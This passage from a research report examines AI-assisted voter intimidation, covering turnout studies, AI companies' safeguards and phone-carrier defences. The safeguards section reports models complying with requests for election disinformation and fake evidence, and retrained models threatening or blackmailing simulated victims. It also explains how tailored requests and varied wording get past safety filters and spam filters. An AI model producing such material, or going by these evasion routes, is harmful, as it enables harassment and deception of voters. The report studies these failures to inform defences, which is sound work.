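So a finding that personalisation barely changes opinions does not show whether it changes what people do. The petition study does not show this either, because it compared persuasive strategies and did not test personalised appeals against generic ones. Its effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the cause, whereas an intimidation campaign tries to stop people from doing what they want to do.

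### Can people recognise a cloned voice?

Voice cloning is another way to tailor a message, since the organiser can choose a speaker the recipient trusts or fears. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners who heard a clone and a real recording of the same speaker took them for the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified an AI-generated voice as artificial about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

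Listeners are probably worse at recognizing fake voices on the phone than in tests, where they know some voices may be fake and the recordings are clearer. But a phone call has context that a test lacks. A New Hampshire voter who found the fake voice of President Biden convincing could still wonder why he would call to tell Democrats not to vote.

Voice cloning should help deception more than plain intimidation, because false warnings depend on the recipient believing the voice and anonymous threats mostly don't. Calls like the one that imitated Mollie Tibbetts are an exception, because the imitation itself was cruel.

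### What suppression does to turnout

Cornwall and Kessler (2012), in *Does Misinformation Demobilize the Electorate?*, studied a real case of voter deception, noting that legal and ethical concerns had kept researchers from running field experiments that deliberately misled voters. Before Canada's 2011 federal election, some voters received automated calls directing them to the wrong polling station, or harassing calls supposedly from a local candidate. The callers appeared to target supporters of the opposition parties.

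Districts with close races tend to have higher turnout and also attract dirty tricks, so comparing affected districts with the rest would be misleading. Cornwall and Kessler instead compared polling stations within each district. They measured how much turnout had changed since 2008 at stations with many opposition voters, relative to stations with many Conservatives, and found that the opposition stations fell further behind in districts with reported calls. The estimated loss was three percentage points, or about 2,500 voters in an average affected district.

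That estimate is based on one list of 27 districts, apparently leaked from Canada's election agency. As the news spread, more people complained and the list grew to 77. With the later lists, the effect was much smaller and not statistically significant. Cornwall and Kessler argue that people who remembered a strange call only after a week of headlines are less reliable witnesses. That is reasonable, but a result that depends this much on which list is used deserves less weight than its size suggests.

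They also describe a mock election on a university campus, whose organisers deliberately gave some participants the wrong information about its timing. Turnout among those participants fell by half, but the effect disappeared when participants had been warned that they might be misinformed. A warning can counter a false date because the person then knows the right one, but it is much harder to see how it would counter a threat.

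Online advertising is a milder case, since none of the categories of ad studied is a threat. For *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026) had about 13,500 Americans install software that recorded the ads they saw in the six weeks before the 2016 presidential election, then looked up whether they had voted. They counted an ad as suppression if it called for a boycott, gave false information about voting, promoted a third-party candidate or attacked the candidate the viewer was likely to support. Turnout was 1.86 points lower among people who had seen such ads (65.89%) than among similar people who hadn't (67.75%).

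Among non-white voters in mostly non-white counties of swing states, whom the advertisers had targeted most heavily, the turnout gap was 17.3 points. That is a large gap for a few Facebook ads, and the comparison is observational. The subgroups are also small, and the advertisers may have known something about their targets that the 35 statistical controls did not capture. Even the overall gap was not statistically significant when Kim and colleagues compared people who had seen suppression ads with people who had seen only other political ads, or no political ads at all.

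Threats backed by state power have the strongest effect on turnout. In August 2022, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, announced the arrests of twenty people with felony convictions on charges of voting illegally in 2020. Many Floridians with convictions had only recently regained the right to vote, under rules so confusing that election officials had let the arrested people register. Police body-camera footage of the arrests spread widely that October.

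Morris, Puello and colleagues (2026), in *Policing the Polls*, matched prison records to voting records and found 47,916 registered voters in Florida who had been in prison. They compared them with other Floridians, weighted to resemble them in age, race, party and neighbourhood. The two groups had voted at nearly the same rate in 2020. After the twenty arrests, turnout among the former prisoners was lower than expected by 3.5 percentage points in the 2022 primary, 12.3 in that November's election and 20 in November 2024. The November 2022 shortfall comes to about 5,900 votes.

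The main weakness is that the researchers had only one earlier year to compare with. Turnout in 2020 may have been unusual because people were excited to vote again, and it might have dropped anyway. But Morris and colleagues found no such drop among former prisoners in New York and Pennsylvania. They also found that people with felony records did not stay away if they had regained their rights under the older, more demanding process and registered before 2019. These voters were presumably surer of their eligibility. The results fit fear better than fading excitement, though some people may have stayed home because they learned from the news that they really were ineligible.

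Florida had got the opposite result ten years earlier, in 2012, when it tried to remove suspected non-citizens from its voter rolls. Biggers and Smith (2018), in *Does threatening their franchise make registered voters more likely to participate?*, compared suspects whose registration the state had formally challenged with suspects whose registration it had not. The two groups had voted at similar rates in earlier elections, but after the challenge, the challenged people were more likely to vote. The effect was clearest among Hispanics, who made up most of the sample. Biggers and Smith attribute this to reactance, the tendency of people to hold on more firmly to a freedom when someone tries to take it away.

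A likely reason for the difference is how sure people were of their rights. A citizen whom the state wrongly suspects of being a foreigner knows the state is wrong. In 2022, someone with a conviction and perhaps an unpaid court fee could not be sure they were allowed to vote, and had just seen people in a similar position arrested at home. If so, false legal warnings should work best on people who are unsure whether they may vote, such as new citizens, and may anger everyone else into voting. Tan Nguyen's letter, which used an ambiguous word for an immigrant, would have reached the readers most likely to believe it.

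None of these studies measures how an anonymous threat by text or phone affects turnout. The Canadian calls are the closest in form, and the Florida arrests are the closest in the fear they caused. But police made the Florida arrests and the governor announced them, so a text from an unknown number would probably have a good deal less effect. Cornwall and Kessler note that in experiments on encouraging people to vote, recorded calls had no detectable effect, while live calls and visits did. It is an open question whether an AI that can hold a conversation would have the same advantage as a live caller, either in frightening voters or in encouraging them.

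### What threats do to the people threatened

Turnout is a poor measure of harm. The Hispanic Floridians who voted in 2012 after receiving a challenge still had to defend their citizenship, and turnout figures count a woman who is afraid on her way to the polls like any other voter.

States United's *Fears Of Election-Related Violence Kept Millions of Women from Voting In 2024* comes closer to measuring fear itself. States United, an American group that campaigns to protect elections, used surveys, focus groups and turnout records. The group concluded that worry about violence and harassment affected how people voted and whether they voted at all, especially among women and other groups that have historically faced discrimination, even though voting was largely safe. The group has an interest in this finding. The study also covers fear of violence from any source, so its result cannot be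 attributed to threatening messages.

Interviews give a better idea of how fear spreads. In 2025, Morris and colleagues spoke to ten people, most of them leaders of organisations that help former prisoners or register voters. Nearly three years after the arrests, they could still describe the governor's press conference or the videos, and most had heard people around them say they were afraid to vote. Few had been put off voting themselves, but their work changed. One long-time voting rights campaigner, for the first time in his life, told people who felt uneasy about their eligibility not to vote, and he hated doing it. Another stopped registering voters after hearing that state investigators were looking for groups that ran legal clinics.

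These accounts come from ten well-connected people recalling what others told them, so they are weak evidence of how common the fear was. But they do show a kind of damage that the cost and turnout figures leave out. A campaign that frightens the few people who help others vote can also affect many who never get a message.

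## Do AI companies' safeguards stop such messages from being made?

AI companies forbid intimidation and have several ways to enforce the ban, but outside researchers have gotten nearly every model they tested to produce at least some harmful material. The safeguards work best against open abuse and mass requests, and worst against false official warnings, which can read exactly like genuine public notices.

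### How the safeguards work

Companies start with usage rules, which customers accept when they sign up. *AgentHarm* (2024), a set of tests for AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, cites Anthropic's rule that users may not "coordinate the harassment or intimidation of an individual or group". OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) bans election interference, deception about where AI content came from, and "demobilization" (discouraging people from voting). OpenAI also bans large-scale campaign messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A version of its policy quoted in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) singled out campaign materials "personalized to or targeted at specific demographics".

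Companies back up their rules by training their models to refuse harmful requests. People or other models rate sample answers, and the company adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer, including refusals. Because the model learns from these examples, it may comply with a harmful request that doesn't resemble them.

Filters are separate programs that check a request before the model answers it, or the answer before the user sees it. They can block the output or lead the company to change it. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that people who ask for images of election interference, or images that might discourage voting, now get cartoons instead of realistic pictures.

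Companies also monitor each account over time, which can reveal patterns that no single request would, such as thousands of warnings about voting in one afternoon. OpenAI restricts or closes accounts that it catches breaking its rules and publishes reports on the abuse it finds.

In June 2026, Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic had published election plans and that Google's elections page mentioned generative AI, but that no other major platform had made a public statement about generative AI in that year's elections. Before the 2024 elections, the big technology companies signed a joint agreement in Munich to keep AI from harming elections. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that the agreement's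 website seemed to have disappeared and that he had seen no recent reporting on whether the companies were keeping their promises.

### Why a polite warning is hard to catch

Tan Nguyen's letter warned that non-citizens who voted could go to jail. An election office might reasonably ask a model to translate the same warning into Spanish. Investigators took an interest in the letter because of who sent it and who received it, information an AI company usually doesn't have.

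Well-meant advice can also be worded identically to a threat. The Florida campaigner who told former prisoners not to vote if they were unsure of their eligibility was trying to keep them out of prison. Someone who wanted fewer of them to vote could send the same message.

A strict filter would block many innocent people. Suppose a model receives a million requests for official-sounding notices, and 100 of them come from people planning intimidation. A filter that catches 90% of the bad requests and blocks 1% of the good ones would block 90 bad requests and about 10,000 good ones. These numbers are invented, but any filter for a rare kind of abuse has this problem, which gives companies a reason to let doubtful requests through.

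Personalisation makes misuse easier for an AI company to recognise. For example, a request to write a different legal warning for each ethnic group is more suspicious than a request for one public notice.

### What election tests found

The Brennan Center tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Norden, who co-wrote the resulting brief, told Hendrix that every chatbot disputed every false election claim the researchers put to it, even under repeated questioning. The same chatbots were much more helpful when the researchers wanted to produce fake evidence for those claims, and all of them gave advice on making it convincing.

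Most of the chatbots refused when the researchers asked for help with a batch of a hundred fakes, on the grounds that this would spread disinformation. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, complied. In one run it said that election disinformation was not on its list of forbidden activities, and in a later run it complied without that remark. Every tool the researchers then used to produce the fakes made a fair number of deceptive images or other media.

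Toluse Olorunnipa described tests of this kind in The Atlantic in October 2026. According to the extract in Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026), chatbots produced fraudulent government documents, fake videos of officials and a realistic picture of FBI agents investigating a voter-registration group. The FBI picture comes closest to intimidation, since word of an investigation alone had made one campaigner in Florida stop registering voters.

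*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the Brennan Center repeated some of its tests in October and still found significant flaws. OpenAI announced its switch to cartoons three days before the article appeared, so the October tests may not reflect the change.

These tests mostly covered fake evidence of election fraud, and a chatbot that will make a picture of a stuffed ballot box might still refuse to write a threat. The refusals of bulk requests are encouraging because an organiser who wants a separate message for each recipient has to make such requests, though one who uses the same script for everyone, as Nguyen did, doesn't need to.

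### Does asking for a tailored message set off the safeguards?

The largest study of tailored disinformation suggests that safeguards do not stop it from being made. In *A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study of the Interplay between LLM Safeguards, Personalisation*, Leite, Arora and colleagues (2025) asked eight models for short articles supporting 324 false stories, in English, Russian, Portuguese and Hindi. Some requests named no audience, while others described a reader by country, generation and political leaning, in 150 combinations. They collected about 1.6 million texts and counted how often a model wrote a fluent article without warning that it might be false.

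| Model | Type | No audience named | Audience named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | closed | 98.0% | 98.8% |
| Mistral Nemo | open-weight | 87.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | open-weight | 86.6% | 93.8% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | open-weight | 89.6% | 93.7% |
| GPT-4o | closed | 83.9% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3 | open-weight | 76.1% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 2 | open-weight | 53.5% | 63.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | closed | 52.4% | 53.3% |

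Naming an audience made seven of the eight models more likely to comply and raised overall compliance from 78.2% to 82.2%. The rise was largest in English, at about eight percentage points, and almost zero in Hindi. An earlier and smaller study, *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation* (2025), also found that personalisation made safety filters less effective. The extra detail may make a request look more like ordinary marketing work, but this is a guess.

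Differences between companies were much larger than the effect of naming an audience. The lowest compliance rates came from a closed model, which people can use only through its maker, and an open-weight one, which anyone can download. Some other models of each kind complied more than 90% of the time.

Even the most cautious model in the table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wouldn't have cost an organiser much. If its refusals were random and the organiser retried each refused request, a 53% success rate would raise the cost of writing 85,000 texts from $19 to about $35. Refusals are not random, since a model tends to refuse some topics consistently, but they become a serious obstacle only if the company also notices the attempts and closes the account.

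The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the texts were false news-style stories about subjects such as vaccines, not threats. Software labelled nearly all the texts, after people had labelled 424 to train and check it. The personalisation was quite simple, probably much simpler than what an organiser with a data broker's file could request.

### Open abuse and newer models

*Echoes of Human Malice in Agents* (Padhi, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that comes closer to harassment. One AI played a harasser and another played the victim, in conversations of up to ten turns. The models were Meta's small open-weight Llama 3.1 8B and Google's closed Gemini 2.0 Flash. An AI judge labelled each turn as a refusal or as one of eight kinds of abuse.

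Without any modification, Llama's harassment succeeded 64% of the time and Gemini's 39%. After researchers retrained both models on abusive conversations, the rates rose to 97% for Llama and 99% for Gemini. Llama's refusal rate fell from 11% to 1%, and Gemini's from 25% to 5%.

Insults were much more common than threats. Before retraining, Llama threatened or tried to blackmail the victim in 4% of conversations and Gemini in 12%. Retraining raised the rates to 12% for Llama and 52% for Gemini. The overall success rates therefore overstate how readily the models would produce the threats and blackmail an intimidation campaign needs, at least before retraining.

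In some versions of the test, the unmodified models' behavior also changed as the conversation went on. Llama often began with insults and then became less abusive, while Gemini's insults rose from about 48% of first turns to 73% of fifth turns. A safeguard that checks only the opening message would miss that increase. The victims were also AIs, though, and real people might have hung up or blocked the number.

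Safeguards on newer models can still fail. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 leading models from 13 families, and every one produced harmful content in all 15 categories, which included harassment and political harms such as election interference. More capable models covered a wider range of harmful subjects and tended to produce worse material, though the link with severity was weak enough to be due to chance. Ma and colleagues set out to collect and study failures, so their results show that every model tested can fail, but not how often an ordinary request would produce harmful content.

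Success rates from different studies are hard to compare because researchers disagree on what counts as a violation. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examines ten requests that another team had used to test models on political activities. The OpenAI policy that team relied on banned material aimed at specific demographics, so a model that wrote a generic campaign script was arguably following the policy. Polite warnings are similarly hard to classify, and none of these studies measured how often models write them for someone with bad intentions.

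### What open-weight models change

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Once a company publishes them, anyone can run the model on their own computer, where the company cannot see requests, filter answers or close accounts. The company's usage rules may still apply, but nobody can monitor whether users follow them. The only safeguard that remains is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and Padhi and colleagues' results for Llama suggest that retraining can remove most of it.

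Some open-weight models rarely refuse such requests to begin with. In January 2026, Macko collected 17,280 social media posts in ten European languages from 16 such models for *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities Targeting Groups*. The posts dealt with six false stories, such as a claim that Ukraine hosts secret American biological laboratories. Some of the requests named a target group, either European conservatives or city dwellers.

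Newer models refused less often than older ones from the same company. Refusal messages appeared in 32% of the texts from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B but in 1% of those from Llama 3.3 70B. For the largest Google Gemma model in the test, the rate fell from 21% in the second generation to 3% in the third. Alibaba's three Qwen3 models almost never refused. Half the requests asked for posts arguing against the false story, so the models probably refused the harmful half more often than these averages suggest.

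The models refused most often in English, at 19%, and least often in Hungarian, at 5%. They also wrote much worse in other languages than in English. Nearly a third of the texts in languages other than English and German contained irrelevant or garbled material. On a scale from 0 to 3, tailoring scored 1.52 on average in English and 0.60 in Estonian. People who speak smaller languages may therefore be given some protection by the models' poor command of those languages, though not by the safeguards.

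That protection is shrinking. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a good laptop, had the best average score for tailoring, 2.21. AI judges gave the scores, and they may be less reliable in small languages.

Macko also ran the posts through three programs that try to detect AI-written text. On average, they caught 77% of the posts. They caught 80% of the posts that weren't tailored to a group and 72% of the well-tailored ones, but only 37% for the larger Gemma 3 model in English. Detection would be of limited use against intimidation anyway, because many honest businesses send AI-written messages and some threats will always come from people.

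### Consent checks for cloned voices

A voice-cloning service can ask for evidence that the speaker has agreed to be cloned. The simplest check is a box the customer ticks to declare that they have permission, which doesn't stop anyone willing to lie. In a stronger check, the speaker reads out a sentence the service has just chosen, and the service compares that recording with the voice sample to be cloned. Someone who has only old recordings of the person would find this hard to pass.

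The fake Biden recording in New Hampshire reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make, according to the Brennan Center. Steve Kramer's contractor probably could not have made it on a service that required the person being cloned to read out a sentence live, because Biden would not have taken part.

Consent checks protect the person whose voice someone wants to copy, but many intimidating calls can be made without copying anyone's voice. A caller posing as a county election clerk or an immigration officer only has to sound believable, because the recipient has never heard the real one. People can also download voice models and run them on their own, as they can with text models, and a service's consent check does not apply to those.

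### Is the writing worth stopping?

Critics of a focus on AI companies can argue that delivery limits these campaigns more than writing does. Even with perfect safeguards, an organiser would still have everything Nguyen and Rhodes had, since a person can write one frightening script in a few minutes. In the worked example of 85,000 texts, delivery made up 99% of the cost when a model wrote the messages. Making delivery harder should therefore hinder an organiser more than a model's refusal does.

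OpenAI's approach to fake images depends partly on other platforms. It adds an invisible watermark and identifying data to the images its tools produce, and it wants social media and messaging platforms, where it says most people come across AI content, to consider these marks when deciding what to recommend. The marks help only if somebody checks them. In the Brennan Center's tests, most chatbots could not recognise AI-made images, even ones they had produced themselves. Google's Gemini improved after a California law requiring identifying data took effect in August 2026, because it began to read that data. Marking images does not help with threats in plain text messages.

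The bottleneck argument is convincing for a campaign with one script. It is weaker when the organiser needs the model throughout, to research each recipient, answer replies or hold live phone conversations, because the company can stop the campaign partway by closing the account. Safeguards may also put off people who wouldn't bother to set up their own model. Musser's suggestion that propagandists respond more to ease of use than to capability supports this.

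Varying the wording of each message can also help a campaign get past phone companies that look for the same text going to thousands of people.

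## How do phone companies block mass calls and texts?

Phone companies can filter texts by looking for copies of the same message, but they generally don't listen to the calls they carry. They judge a call by the company it came from, the number it shows and the caller's pattern of dialling. American companies do this with digital signatures, a federal database of phone companies and software that looks for suspicious calling patterns. Texts have no signatures, so companies rely on registering senders and scanning their messages.

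### How phone companies sign a call

Phone companies use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to digitally sign calls and vouch for the number shown. Under the 2019 TRACED Act, the FCC told them to adopt it on their internet-based networks by June 2021. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), which proposes stricter rules, explains how the system works. An organiser might have a commercial dialling platform show a local number that belongs to somebody else, as Scott Rhodes did in Brooklyn, Iowa.

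The phone company that first puts the call on the network gives it a grade, called an attestation, for how far it can vouch for the caller. An A means the company knows its customer and knows they are allowed to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but can't vouch for the number. A C means it can vouch for neither, typically because the call came from another company. The organiser's call should get a B at best, because the number isn't the organiser's.

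The company then puts the grade, the number and its own name into a short record and signs it with a private key, a code that only the company holds. The signed record travels inside the message that sets up the call, through any companies in between, to the recipient's phone company. That company looks up the matching public key to check that the company named in the record signed it and that nobody has changed it since. The result helps it decide whether to deliver the call, label it as likely spam or block it.

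To sign calls, a phone company needs a digital certificate that confirms its identity. Eleven approved organisations issue these certificates, but only to companies that hold a token from the system's administrator. An industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), sets the rules for granting and revoking tokens. A company that loses its token can no longer sign calls once its certificates expire.

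### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that a particular phone company vouched for a number, and how strongly, but not that the message is true or the speaker is human. According to *What is STIR/SHAKEN, and what are attestation levels A, B and C?*, an explainer from the messaging company Bird, the grade describes "the provider's knowledge, not the call's quality". An organiser who openly rented a number could properly receive an A for calls that play threats in a cloned voice.

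The grade also depends on the honesty and care of the company that gives it. Each company chooses how to check whether a customer may use a number, and it earns money from the calls it lets through. The carrier for the fake Biden calls gave them an A even though they showed somebody else's number, and it later paid a penalty.

TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, publishes monthly figures from hundreds of phone companies that use its products. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) gives these results for each grade:

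| Grade | Share of calls received | Robocalls among calls with this grade |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% |

Calls graded C were nearly five times as likely to be robocalls as calls graded A. But A calls are so much more common that they made up about 39% of the graded robocalls, and 92% of the C calls weren't robocalls. A carrier that blocked every C call and delivered every A call would stop many calls that weren't robocalls and let many robocalls through.

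Among the ten signing companies with the highest share of robocalls, 71% of calls had an A grade. Some of those grades may be correct, since a robocaller can hold a number legitimately, but others are wrong. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* reports that about 75 investigations of suspected illegal calls that year found a spoofed number with an A grade, and that in about 45 the call came from a hacked calling platform. TNS (2026), which sells call-analysis software, warns that some fraudulent calls start inside a carrier's own trusted network and receive an A grade without a proper check.

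The FCC has tried to make phone companies accountable for the grades they give calls. Some companies used to have another firm sign their calls with that firm's certificate, which hid who had vouched for the caller. Since September 2025, the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025) has required each company to choose the grades itself and use its own certificate, though it can still hire someone to do the technical work. STI-GA (2026) reports that more than 550 companies joined the system in 2025, mostly between June and September, bringing the total to more than 1,900.

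### Where signatures get lost

STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that carry calls using internet technology. Many smaller phone companies still have older switching equipment, which has no place for the signature in the data that sets up a call. If a signed call crosses one of these older networks, the recipient's company receives it without a signature.

In TransNexus's August 2026 figures, only 54.8% of calls still had a signature when they arrived, the highest share it had recorded. TNS found that in 2025, 85% of the traffic between seven of the biggest American providers was signed, compared with 17.5% of the traffic between smaller ones. Rural recipients like the residents of Brooklyn may therefore get less protection than people in cities, depending on which company serves them.

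In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, TransNexus says it suspects that some providers deliberately route calls over older networks to remove the evidence that they signed them. It offers no proof, and any single call could have an innocent explanation, but the FCC takes the possibility seriously enough to have proposed banning the practice. An FCC fact sheet from April 2026 also lists proposals to end the two remaining hardship exemptions, to make companies in the middle of a call's route sign any call that reaches them unsigned, and to require the blocking of unauthenticated calls.

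Blocking unsigned calls would give small companies a strong reason to upgrade, but it could also cut off their customers if the companies upgraded late. An alternative is to send the authentication information by another route. In 2025 the FCC proposed recognising ways of authenticating calls on older networks and requiring companies to pass the information along unaltered, according to PolicyRisk's *FCC considers caller-ID authentication rules for companies on older networks*.

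### The Robocall Mitigation Database

The FCC also regulates which phone companies may send calls to each other. Since 2021 it has run the Robocall Mitigation Database, in which every company that carries calls must say whether it signs them and how it keeps illegal robocalls off its network. A company may accept calls directly only from companies in the database, so removal from the database cuts a company off from the rest of the American phone system. The database had more than 11,000 filings in July 2026, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026).

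Removal is a severe penalty, but companies can get around it. In December 2024 the FCC ordered the removal of more than 2,000 filings that broke its rules. STI-GA looked for those companies among the ones authorised to sign calls, found 52 possible matches and revoked the tokens of only seven. Some of the others had a second filing under an owner's or affiliate's name, and some quickly filed again and worked with the FCC to meet the rules. In 2025 STI-GA's administrator also revoked 99 tokens for unpaid fees and another 99 for missing financial data.

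Dishonest companies can also come back under new names. Investigators found an average of 30 or more new providers a month in 2025, and some database filings used the stolen identities of real companies. Since February 2026 the FCC has been able to fine a company $10,000 for false information and $1,000 for failing to update a filing, and the penalties accumulate daily until it corrects the problem, according to JSI's *FCC Establishes New Penalties and Requirements for Robocall Mitigation Database Filings* (2026). Companies must also recertify their filings every year. In July 2026 the FCC proposed tighter screening of new filers and more ways to remove bad ones. It was the agency's fifth major robocall proposal since late March, according to a law firm's alert, *FCC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026).

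A small number of companies carry most of the illegal calls. ZipDX, a conference-call company that analyses robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had examined and 45 carriers for 90%. If that is right, cutting off a few dozen companies would do more to stop illegal calls than any improvement to signatures. A task force of state attorneys general has tried something similar. It sent warning letters to 37 smaller providers, after which 13 left the database and 19 stopped turning up in investigations, according to Mondaq's *AGs call out major providers in ongoing robocall crackdown*. The task force then wrote to four much larger companies.

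The FCC requires phone companies to take reasonable steps to ensure that the providers sending them calls are not passing on large amounts of illegal traffic. Its May 2026 proposal would extend this duty to every illegal call, regardless of volume. Companies would have to find out who owns each provider that sends them calls, verify that information, monitor the provider's traffic, and cut it off if it is probably a source of illegal calls.

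These measures target companies whose business is carrying fraudulent calls by the million. An intimidation campaign may instead come from a customer of a respectable company, as Rhodes's did. The rule requiring phone companies to know their customers matters more in cases like his. In April 2026, the FCC asked for comments on making companies verify and keep specific information about their customers.

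Controlling who gets phone numbers can also limit abuse, because a caller with a large supply can drop each number as people start to block it. In December 2025 the FCC extended its certification rules to all internet phone companies with direct access to numbers, after finding that the earlier rules covered only new applicants. In November 2026 it voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from such access, according to *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers* (Mack, 2026).

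### Tracing a call back to its source

Traceback means following a call back through each company that carried it to find who placed it. The TRACED Act provides for a single group to coordinate this work, and the FCC has chosen the Industry Traceback Group, run by the trade association USTelecom. The group's director told Congress that it starts with a suspicious call, which it may learn of from call-analysis software, law enforcement or a honeypot (an unused number set up to attract illegal calls) (Bercu, 2025). It asks the company that delivered the call which company passed the call to it, then asks that earlier company the same question, and so on until it reaches the source. A route can include half a dozen companies or more.

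A signature can shorten the search because it names the company that vouched for the caller. In 65% of the group's tracebacks in 2025, the company where the call started had signed it. Signatures can also mislead investigators. In about 1,000 tracebacks, a company further along the route had given the call an A or a B, and in some, the company that signed had not carried the call.

The share of traced calls that started abroad fell from about half in 2020 to under 10% in 2025. This matters for enforcement because American regulators can reach companies in the United States much more easily. But the group relies on companies to report their own location, and a dishonest company could give a false one. Its sample also includes only suspected illegal calls from certain sources, so it may not represent illegal calls as a whole.

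Traceback comes too late to protect the people who answer the first calls, but it can stop the rest of a campaign and give investigators a name, or at least an account. It works only if someone notices the calls. Fraud campaigns place enough calls to reach honeypots regularly, but 837 calls to one small town might never reach one, and investigators would probably learn of them only from the people who answered.

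The industry says these efforts are working. USTelecom's *Illegal Robocalls Issue Brief* (2025) puts scam robocalls more than 80% below their peak. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025) counts robocalls of all kinds, and its total for the first ten months of 2025 was 44.5 billion, up nearly 2% from the same period in 2024. October's total, however, was 24% below that of October 2024. Both reports can be right, since many robocalls are lawful and scammers have partly moved to texts. Readers can't tell from either report whether threatening calls have become rarer.

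### Blocking suspicious calls

Some numbers should never appear on an incoming call, such as a number that no phone company has issued or a tax office line that only receives calls. Phone companies keep lists of these numbers and must block calls that show them. The lists work well against callers who impersonate a government office by spoofing its public hotline. They can't stop callers from spoofing an ordinary person's number, as in the fake Biden calls, because the owner makes real calls from it.

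For other numbers, carriers use software that checks calling patterns. A number looks suspicious if it suddenly places thousands of calls, most of them very short and many unanswered. The software also uses complaints, the attestation and the reputation of the company that signed. TNS says it analyses over 1.5 billion call events a day for more than 500 phone companies. Rhodes's 837 calls around Brooklyn would have been about one in 1.8 million of those events, but still unusual for one number calling one town.

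WBAP's *Illegal Robocalls Still Hit Billions A Year* (2026) reports that customers may themselves have to turn on blocking tools from Apple, Google, AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon. It also reports that the FCC published guides to these tools in September 2026. People who never change their phone's settings may therefore get less protection.

### How carriers check mass texts

Texts go through a different chain of companies than calls do. A business that wants to send texts in bulk usually hires a mass-texting company, which passes the messages to an aggregator, a firm with a direct connection to the carriers. In *How did racist mass texts bypass some anti-spam guardrails after the election?*, McLaughlin (2025) reported for NPR that several of these companies check the sender or the message before it reaches a phone.

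Blocking starts with registration. The industry created the Campaign Registry in 2020, after strict filters had failed to stop abusers who kept getting new numbers. A business that wants to text from ordinary ten-digit numbers must describe its campaign in detail, pass vetting and wait for approval. Industry guidelines also tell businesses to get recipients' consent and let them unsubscribe. The Campaign Registry keeps the records but does not block messages itself. Carriers use its records to decide what to block, and regulators can use them when imposing fines. Separate bodies register toll-free numbers and short codes, the five- or six-digit numbers that television contests use for voting.

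An organiser could lie on the form, but they would have to invent a business that passes vetting, and they would leave records with several companies, as Tan Nguyen did with his mailing firm. Mass-texting companies may offer free trials, which abusers can try to use before registering. Text-Em-All now lets trial users send only fixed, generic messages.

Most companies in the chain then run their own content filters, and many use AI. The simplest filters check for known scam links, slurs or the same text going to many people. Others try to classify messages by meaning. One mass-texting company's software flagged a draft of the November 2024 texts as possibly related to human trafficking. Several companies with different filters are more likely to catch a message than one company is, but some of those texts, which had no link or obvious slur, got past all of the filters.

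Registration applies to businesses that send texts through software. Texts between individuals, which the industry calls person-to-person messages, are exempt because registering would be a nuisance for ordinary users. Apps that give out free phone numbers let strangers pass off their messages as ordinary personal texts. The senders of the November 2024 texts used such apps after mass-texting companies turned them away. In *The shady business of mass texting* (McLaughlin, 2025), Jon Greenlee, co-founder of a mass-texting company, says the episode exposed a weakness in person-to-person texting.

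### Why texts have no signature

STIR/SHAKEN puts its signature in the message that sets up an internet-based call. An ordinary text has no such message, and the FCC's signing rules cover voice services. Texts travel through separate systems, which carriers and aggregators would have to redesign together to add signatures. Since 2023 the FCC has required mobile carriers to block texts that appear to come from invalid or unused numbers, which gives texts part of the protection that lists of forbidden numbers give calls.

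A signature for texts would stop a sender from showing somebody else's number, but it might help less than expected because the people behind mass texts often have real numbers from free services. The company that issued the number could truthfully confirm that the sender had a right to use it, but it wouldn't know who the sender was unless it had checked their identity at sign-up.

Encrypted messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Signal are outside this system, and The Campaign Registry doesn't cover them. Their messages travel over the internet as scrambled data, so a mobile carrier can see that a customer is using the app but can't read the messages or tell who sent them. The app's owner can't read the messages either, but it can see how many an account sends, act when recipients report abuse and close the account. An organiser then has to buy new accounts.

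### What AI changes

Generative AI most weakens filters that look for copies of the same message. A model can write 85,000 messages in which no two share a sentence, so a filter that counts identical texts won't catch them. A filter that judges meaning has a better chance, because messages telling people that they will go to jail for voting still mention jail and voting, however they are worded. But genuine notices from election offices also mention both, and a polite warning is as hard for a carrier to classify as it is for an AI company.

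Other defences don't depend on wording. A number that texts thousands of strangers in an hour looks unusual even if every message is unique. Senders have to identify themselves when they register, whether a person or a machine writes their messages, and a call is traced back through the same companies whether the voice is human or synthetic. Spreading the messages over more numbers would make each number less conspicuous, but the organiser would have to get those numbers from somebody.

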